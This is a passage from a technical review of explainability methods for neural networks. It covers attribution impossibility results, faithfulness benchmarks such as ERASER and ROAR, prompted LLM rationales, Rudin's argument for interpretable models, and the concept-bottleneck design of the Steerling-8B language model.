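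- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

Take any rule for answering the user's question from the scores. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all models that rise within the range in one particular way, and b its lowest probability among those that fall in one particular way. The theorem states that

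a + b ≤ 1

No rule can guarantee better accuracy across the two groups than tossing a coin, which is right half the time for each. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for one group can be right as little as 10% of the time for the other.

The proof constructs models with opposite behaviour and the same score. Suppose the feature has the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1. One model is f(x) = x. The other rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces any such method to give the feature a score of 1. But a slight increase in the feature raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second. With more features, the same construction works for models that ignore all the others, because linearity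 then gives those features no share of the total.

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to it. The result also covers SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further assumptions about the model.

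Plain gradients are better at showing whether the model responds to a small change in the input. They always show this if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods may still fail because they also depend on the distant baseline. Integrated Gradients fixes saturation by measuring what a feature adds compared with the baseline, but it loses information about what happens near the input. In the example, the score of 1 correctly measures what the feature adds but doesn't show how the model responds to small changes.

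A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but the methods might still work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, which is a harsh test, since people rarely want to know about one pixel.

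Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, but their scores have no guaranteed connection to the user's question. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the usual methods are informative. It also doesn't rule out methods that give up completeness, or better results for networks with known structure. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid it.

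The most direct alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs this takes if the model's output cannot change faster than its input. To detect whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, five randomly chosen values are enough for a success rate of about 92%, with no false alarms. For ten features that can change together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs is therefore small for a specific question about a few features, but can be very large when searching a whole input for unexpected interactions.

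### Training networks for more meaningful gradients

Instead of looking for a better way to read gradients, developers can change the network so that its gradients are easier to interpret. The simplest method adds a penalty to the training cost:

cost = prediction loss + λ × (size of the logit gradient)²

The penalty discourages steep ripples that barely affect the loss. It also discourages a steep shared function g, even though g has no effect on the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret tested the penalty on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. They compared it with score matching, which trains the logits to describe what images of each class look like, and with a reversed version of score matching that should make the gradients worse.

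One experiment examined what the gradients contained by starting from random images and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raised a class's logit. It then tested whether a separate classifier could recognise the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
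| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Score matching lowered it by 5.8 points, although some settings did better. Recognisable images show that the gradients contain information about the classes, but not that they explain individual predictions.

A second experiment came closer to that. The researchers replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with the penalty or score matching kept the most accuracy, but this could have been because they were more robust to damaged images. So the researchers used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace, and tested all the choices on the ordinary network. It stayed more accurate when the pixels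 were chosen using the two regularized networks' gradients than when they were chosen using its own.

This rules out robustness as the whole explanation. It is also a reason for caution, because gradients from one network can predict another network's behaviour if they pick out things that matter to any competent classifier, such as the animal rather than the background, yet they may not reveal a shortcut that only one of the networks has learned. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend not using logit gradients for explanations or, failing that, using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

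Redesigning the layers is a more thorough change. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks in 2022, replacing the usual linear units with units that compute

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

where w is a weight vector of length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number greater than 1. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, the output is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights, but only 0.25 at an angle of 60 degrees, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary linear unit. A unit can therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

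For any given input, the cosine factors are fixed numbers, so the network reduces to a single matrix multiplied by the input. Each pixel or word then has an exact contribution, and these add up to the logit. But the matrix depends on the input, so a contribution generally differs from the change in the logit when that pixel or word is removed. For a single unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (1, 1), the contributions are 0.59 and 0.79, which add up to an output of about 1.39. Setting the first input to zero also changes the cosine, and the output falls to 0.64. That is a drop of 0.75, although the first input's contribution was 0.59.

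Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained their diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, on masked text, so developers can mask a word and run the model again without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input. This measures the effect of removing the word without relying on a gradient. The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate how the design itself affects performance.

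All of these repairs require training a new network or retraining an old one, so they lose the original appeal of gradients, which need no extra training. They also cannot explain a decision that an existing model has already made. If a bank's model has rejected an applicant, a retrained version may have clearer gradients but reject the same person for a different reason, or approve the loan.

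## Testing the three kinds of explanation against each other

Researchers can't check explanations against known labels, as they do a classifier's predictions, because nobody has a record of what led the network to its output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a record would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use substitutes for this record, and the ranking of the three kinds of explanation depends partly on which substitute they choose.

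### Agreement with human highlights

One substitute is to ask people which words support the right answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for comparing explanations, brings together seven datasets with these words highlighted. Their texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical articles averaging nearly 5,000. Annotators mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 on the six datasets where the team measured it (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

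Highlights are therefore a reasonable standard for plausibility, but they contain no information about the model. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, attention ranked the human-marked words higher than gradients did. Yet deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, compared with 0.077 for gradients. Human highlights also justify the correct answer, as *UNIREX* points out, so a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well differ from them.

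### Keeping and deleting words

For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures based on p, the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Suppose a classifier gives "high" a probability of 0.88 for "golden colour stale smell", 0.80 for "golden colour" alone and 0.40 for "stale smell" alone. The rationale "golden colour" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. The rationale "stale smell" has a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.48. Either score can be negative, because removing words sometimes raises the probability.

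Attention and gradients give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. For these methods, the benchmark takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the results. The table shows comprehensiveness, with LIME and randomly chosen words for comparison.

| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
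| Yes-or-no questions | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Inference | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Gradients beat attention on every task, in line with Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments. But attention had the better sufficiency score on five of the seven, so the benchmark does not establish which is better. On the yes-or-no questions, both had worse sufficiency scores than random words. The first two rows mean little, because the texts were too long for BERT and the replacement models performed poorly. LIME did best on most tasks, but it had an advantage because, like the benchmark, it alters the text and observes the output.

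Rationale extractors don't fit this test well. A select-then-predict model bases its prediction on the rationale alone, so its sufficiency is zero by design. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction and report only their task performance and agreement with human highlights. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would not expose collusion between the extractor and the predictor either. If the extractor selects a full stop to signal "positive", the predictor is fully confident when it receives only the full stop and loses that signal when the full stop is deleted, so both scores would look excellent.

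The team found that the extractors were fragile. They rebuilt the method of Lei and colleagues on BERT and trained it without human highlights. They also trained a pipeline in which one BERT model learned from human highlights to pick sentences and another made predictions from those sentences. Overlap is the F1 score for matching the human-marked words.

| Task | Full text: performance | 2016 method: performance | 2016 method: overlap | Pipeline: performance | Pipeline: overlap |
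|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.860 | 0.145 |
| Fact checking | 0.870 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.812 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.344 | 0.519 |
| Inference | 0.960 | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.733 | 0.701 |

On three of these tasks, the 2016 method selected none of the words that people had marked. For reading comprehension and common-sense questions, the researchers attribute this to a breakdown in its REINFORCE training. The method still scored within about a point of the full-text model on those two tasks, so nobody would have noticed the failure from its predictions.

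### When the model has never seen a damaged text

Both measures assume that a model still gives sensible predictions when words are deleted from a text, but ordinary training doesn't include such texts. A drop in confidence may mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the remaining text is unlike the training data.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploits this difference. Its method adds a detector that distinguishes full texts from cut-up ones, and changes the output only for the cut-up ones. On the clinical trials task, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, while the model's F1 on full texts stayed at 58.2. A developer can therefore get a good score with meaningless explanations.

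Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar input lowers an image classifier's accuracy. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

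Their answer was to retrain after every deletion, a test they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A good ranking puts the useful pixels first in line for removal, so low accuracy is a good result for the method. The team also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell rapidly even under the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking seem reasonably good. When the model was retrained, accuracy under that ranking held until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the useful ones.

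The experiments took a lot of computation because they trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in total. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, for one dataset of bird photographs and one of food.

| Ranking | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
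| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random choice of pixels, partly because of the signs of their scores. The rankings put strongly negative pixels last, so those pixels stayed in the image, though they may be just as informative as the positive ones. Squaring removes the sign, and squaring a single gradient map brought it slightly above random. The very large gain came only from combining squaring with averaging over noisy copies, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

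It would be a mistake to read the bottom row as proof that squared SmoothGrad is the most faithful method.

ROAR measures newly trained networks, not the one that produced the explanations. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) also object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that the altered images can leak the answer, since the pattern of blanked pixels may indicate the class, much as a selector can encode the answer in what it selects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented at a 2026 workshop, reports a "persistent blurriness bias" in the test. This bias may have helped squared SmoothGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

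### Giving the model practice with missing words

Madsen and colleagues instead use training to solve the problem of unfamiliar input. They fine-tune RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on batches in which half the texts are intact and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. The finished model can then handle any combination of missing words, so testing an explanation requires no further training.

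This training did not reduce performance on intact texts across the 16 datasets tested, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on artificial reasoning tasks. When every word was masked, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class, while the new models matched that rule. A statistical test of the models' internal states also consistently classed masked texts as similar to the training data only after the new training.

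To score an explanation, the researchers mask the most important tokens, recalculate the importance of the remaining tokens, and repeat until every token is masked. They compare the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than random masking, and 100 means performance drops immediately to its level with every token masked. Methods that use signed importance scores can score above 100 because they can remove the evidence for the right class and push the model towards the wrong one.

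| Method | Film review sentences | Questions that need two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40 | 96 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −12 | 66 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 24 | 92 |
| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 106 | 136 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 45 | 98 |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 171 | 136 |
| Leave-one-out, size only | 55 | 96 |
| Search for the best masking order | 187 | 139 |

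Methods that mask words generally did best. They have an advantage because they perform the same operation as the test, and the search in the bottom row optimises the test score directly. That advantage is fair if a user wants to know what happens when a word is missing. Among the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients with signs was clearly the best, which contradicts its poor result under ROAR. The nine methods in the study did not include attention weights, and the results apply only to models trained in this way.

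### Shortcuts with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues came closest to knowing the true reason for a model's predictions, because they planted tokens that determined the label. The L2 norm of the gradient beat gradient times input on BERT but lost to it on an LSTM with a single planted token, so the ranking depended on the model. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed did better than the recommended ones.

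The test suits a developer who suspects that a model has learned a shortcut from its data, but it is less useful for finding subtler reasons for a prediction, such as a combination of words spread over a paragraph. Madsen and colleagues add that a ranking from altered data may not hold for the model and data that someone wants to explain, especially since the rankings changed with both. Still, their own test also ranked gradient times input below the L2 norm on a model similar to BERT, a rare case in this literature of two quite different tests agreeing.

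### Explanations made to pass the test

If sufficiency and comprehensiveness define a good explanation, developers can train for them. *UNIREX* adds both to the training cost of a classifier, along with an optional reward for matching human highlights:

cost = prediction loss + a × faithfulness loss + b × plausibility loss

The classifier still reads the whole text, so it avoids most of the accuracy loss of a select-then-predict model. A separate network can learn to produce the highlights, or a fixed method such as Integrated Gradients can supply them. These are the results on film review sentences:

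| Training | Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| *UNIREX* | Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| *UNIREX* | Learned network | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| *UNIREX* | Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| *UNIREX* | Opposite of human highlights | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |

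The last two rows show a result that the paper should have discussed more. After this training, random highlights had higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients had on the ordinary model. Training may have made the classifier more sensitive to deletions in general, so comprehensiveness scores from different models are not comparable. The random highlights did score poorly on sufficiency in this case. The ordinary baseline was also weak, because the researchers computed Integrated Gradients with 3 steps instead of the usual 50 to save time.

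In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) choose the explanation method separately for each text, without changing the model. They run six methods, including attention, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, and remove each method's rationale from the text. They keep the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. On reading comprehension, this gave a normalised comprehensiveness score of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for the best single method. Letting the procedure also choose the rationale's length, and whether it should be one unbroken passage, raised the score to 0.69.

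An increase in comprehensiveness was almost certain, because the selection rule is nearly the same as that measure. Sufficiency is a more independent check, and it got worse on three of the four datasets when only the method varied. No single method was best on every dataset, which is a more useful finding. LIME beat attention weights multiplied by their gradients on reading comprehension but lost to them on film review sentences. Removing that combination of attention and gradients from the pool of methods lowered comprehensiveness on clinical trials from 0.84 to 0.70.

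The input masks of Brinner and Zarrieß also optimise both measures directly, for one text at a time. On film reviews, the masks scored 0.518 for comprehensiveness and 0.028 for sufficiency. The better of two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 0.528 and 0.048, and plain gradients scored only 0.287 and 0.132. A sampled version of the Shapley method did best on both measures, with 0.728 and −0.015. The masks best matched the passages people had marked, with an F1 of 0.163 compared with at most 0.125 for the other methods. Each mask takes two to three minutes to compute. Brinner and Zarrieß, like Chrysostomou and Aletras, left out trained rationale extractors because these do not explain an existing model, so direct comparisons across all three families are scarce.

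### Asking a language model for its reasons

Users can also ask a language model which words mattered to its answer. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these prompted rationales with attention and gradients in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They masked the words that each method selected and counted how often the model changed its answer.

At first the test hardly worked because Mistral-7B gave nearly the same answer whatever it read, and was right on only 31% of three-way inference questions. Masking the entire input changed none of its answers, so no explanation could score well. The researchers suspect that similar failures caused earlier findings that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. They therefore fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows the share of inference answers that changed.

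| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when asked | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Highest attention | 43.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% |
| Largest gradient | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest gradient times input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

For two of the three models, the words the model named mattered less than random ones. Gradient times input beat prompting in all nine combinations of model and task, while attention beat prompting in five, tied in two and lost in two. Some margins on the other tasks were tiny. The fact-checking test had 300 texts, so one percentage point is three texts.

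In seven of the nine combinations, masking the words people had marked changed more answers than masking the words any of the methods picked, so the gradients must have missed words the models depended on. All three models are small and old by current standards, and masking can disrupt a language model just as it disrupts a classifier. Later comparisons have the same problem, as the 2026 tests of AttnLRP and HETA also rely on masking or perturbing the input.

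### When explanations disagree

In practice, people rarely run these tests. They apply a few methods and look at the results, which often conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The paper calls for principled measures that would show which explanation to trust.

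Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may answer different questions. In the saturation example, the gradient was 0.034, which measures the effect of changing the feature slightly, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.993, which measures the effect of removing it completely. A user can choose between the methods by deciding which of these effects matters.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats the amount of disagreement as adjustable by developers. This would spare users some confusion. It is a weaker way to make explanations faithful, because methods that agree can share the same fault, and the training changes the model they explain.

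### Whether highlights help people

Most human studies test whether an explanation lets people guess what a model will do. Contrastive gradients helped people guess which word GPT-2 preferred, but the graduate students who studied rationale extractors did no better than chance at matching rationales to sentences. Neither experiment compared the three kinds of explanation or measured whether people made better decisions.

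*UNIREX* includes a small study with 50 film review sentences and five annotators, who saw highlighted sentences and guessed each model's prediction. They were right 84% of the time with highlights from the learned network and 72% of the time with highlights from a version based on Integrated Gradients. They scored 92% without highlights, but that score measures agreement with the true label rather than with a model's prediction, so it doesn't show that highlights made the annotators less accurate. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other.

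The most worrying result came from a version of A2R, the select-then-predict model with a second predictor, that was also trained on human highlights. Its rationales closely resembled human ones, and annotators felt more confident with them than with those of any other model. But the model often predicted the wrong label. Annotators chose the label that the highlights supported, so they guessed the model's prediction correctly only 41% of the time.

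## Whether a model should be changed so that it can be explained

Researchers who test explanations usually start from an existing model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models that people can follow from the start.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. The case against explaining such models rests on four claims:

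1. Nobody can guarantee that a post hoc explanation of a black box is faithful.
2. A built-in explanation can come with that guarantee, because it is what the model actually computes.
3. Interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy.
4. Some decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, are too serious for an explanation that might be false.

If all four are true, developers should use interpretable models for those decisions.

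Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If the people who enter them make independent mistakes 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
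- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest cost:

cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

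With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A defendant can check the result by hand.

### Are post hoc explanations always wrong?

Rudin claims that any explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same function, so people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when.

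This reasoning works for explanations that are simpler copies of a model. A gradient or a deletion test instead gives a single fact about the model, so it can be incomplete without being false. For example, if deleting "golden colour" lowers the probability of "high" from 0.88 to 0.40, that result is true even though it omits almost everything else about the classifier.

People usually want to draw a conclusion from an explanation, and that conclusion can be false even when the explanation is accurate. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. Both may correctly show where the network responds, but neither shows why it would choose the dog over the flute. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, by Madsen and colleagues, adds that without guarantees, nobody could know if someone had proposed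 a faithful post hoc method. That goes a little too far, since planted shortcuts and similar tests do provide evidence. But this evidence applies only to particular models and inputs, so Rudin's claim that there is no guarantee still holds.

### How much a built-in explanation guarantees

Even a short list of rules can give a misleading explanation. Suppose a 30-year-old has five prior offences. Someone who follows the CORELS list would explain the prediction by saying that the person is not a man aged 18 to 20, is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences. Only the last condition matters, because the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three offences, whatever their age. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read directly from interpretable models can contain any amount of such redundancy, but notes that software can compute explanations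 without it very efficiently for decision trees and lists of rules.

Neural networks are harder to make explainable because designers usually constrain only part of the network. Madsen and colleagues give the example of neural module networks, which answer a question by running a sequence of small networks with names like "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". People can read the sequence, but each module is an ordinary network, and little ensures that it performs the operation it is named after.

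Rudin's preferred design for images also leaves part of the calculation unexplained. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. This sum is the model's actual calculation, so the explanation is faithful at that step. But a learned network computes the features being compared, and a person cannot easily tell whether two heads count as similar because of their markings or the lighting.

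### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concepts that people have named. One network estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and a second step predicts the label from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, with a weighted sum as the second step. A model of a beer's look might use two concepts:

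score = 2 × (bright colour) + 1 × (thick foam)

If the first network estimates 0.9 for bright colour and 0.4 for thick foam, these concepts contribute 1.8 and 0.4 to a score of 2.2. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the final answer.

The weakness is that an estimate can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose drinkers prefer beers from a famous brewery. The first network could learn to output 0.99 for bright beers from that brewery and 0.90 for other bright beers. Both values correctly indicate a bright colour, but the difference raises the score of the famous brewery's beers by 0.18. Researchers call this leakage. It resembles collusion between a selector and a predictor, since both hide information in something that looks like an explanation.

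Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who build models of this kind, distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. The contribution of 1.98 from "bright colour" is causally faithful, because setting that concept to zero would lower the score by exactly 1.98. It is not semantically faithful, because the concept's name leaves out the brewery, so a reader may not understand the reason for the score even though the calculation is exact.

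Koh and colleagues addressed this problem by training the two steps separately and giving the second step the true concept labels during training. Training then cannot push the first network to pass on other information that would improve the final prediction. However, the model can use only what the labels describe, and no fixed set of concepts describes everything useful in a text. Later models for generating text and images therefore added unlabelled concepts to represent the rest.

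### Evidence on the cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate, though many researchers assume this. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows such a trade-off without any data or units.

Two of Rudin's counterexamples come from practice. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

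Rudin also offers a theoretical reason, based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. When the data allow many different models to do well, this set is large, so it probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation.

These examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or payment history. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the input is raw pixels or sound. Rationale extractors often lose accuracy on text, so the credit and grid results don't settle the question for language models.

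### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs tested the question on language with Steerling-8B, its 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from August 2026. The model's final steps include a version of the concept bottleneck.

The team first built a list of concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents, then condensing about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts. These range from broad topics such as politics to narrow machine learning techniques. In a blind test, people saw words associated with a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

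The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It divides each hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the named ones. The model also learns three times as many unknown concepts, without labels. The module multiplies each concept's vector by an activation between 0 and 1. Because the output layer is linear, every token's logit can be split into contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and a remainder. For instance, a logit of 5.0 for "olive" might consist of 2.6 from known concepts such as Mediterranean cuisine, 1.8 from unknown concepts and 0.6 from the remainder.

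The labels show which concepts occur in a passage but not which tokens express them. Training therefore combines the activations of the passage's masked tokens:

probability that the concept occurs = 1 − product of (1 − activation) over those tokens

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784, so one strong activation is enough to produce a high value. Extra terms in the training loss push the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones miss and discourage overlap between the two. Training also drops the remainder at random, so that the model relies on it less.

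The rest of the design follows from the team's definition of inherent interpretability, which has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How the design addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation help to compute the output | Concepts sit just before the output layer |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | The output layer is linear |
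| Validity | Training covers the changes that people use to test the explanation | The model learns from masked text |
| Interpretation | The human descriptions fit what the parts represent | Labels tie known concepts to their names |
| Coverage | The explained parts account for a large enough share of the prediction | Training discourages a large remainder |

The validity condition is one reason the team chose a diffusion model, for which a hidden word is a familiar kind of input.

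### What Steerling-8B leaves unexplained

The three parts of each logit add up to it exactly, but they would do so even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder is whatever the concepts miss. The paper acknowledges that a large remainder would make the division "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". How useful the division is therefore depends on how much the concepts cover and whether their names are right.

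The team measures coverage by adding up the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs. Before instruction tuning, known and unknown concepts made up 87.6% of the total, and the remainder made up 12.4%. But the 87.6% includes unknown concepts, which had no names during training, so the share that a person could read directly from the known concepts must be smaller.

Removing the remainder would have raised coverage to 100% by construction. The team tried this in a smaller model and found that it reduced capability too much, so they kept the remainder. This is a trade-off between interpretability and performance, although the project challenges the idea that such a trade-off exists.

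Leakage also remains possible. Early in training, the team often replaced the model's estimates of known concepts with the true labels, partly to prevent leakage. They phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests whether a known concept contains extra information. Their measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction tuning.

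The concept module explains only the last step. If the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the logit of "olive", the module doesn't show how the transformer arrived at that concept. Steerling-8B scores the input words with Integrated Gradients. This method guarantees the total of the scores, but a word's score may differ from the effect of masking that word. The team states that its guarantees cover specific questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head.

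### What the design cost

To measure the cost, the team trained small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict the next token. In each case they fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × computeᵇ

where a more negative b means faster improvement. For ordinary models, b was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times more computing power reduced the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 12% and 15%. The team describes the effect of the module as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale.

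The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models start with a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The steeper curves therefore don't show that the module makes models better. The experiment is good evidence that the disadvantage did not grow over the range tested, but weaker evidence of its size in much larger models.

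The comparison with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power is less favourable than the headline gap of about 10%. The gap widened after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks:

| Model | Average before instruction tuning | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
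| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

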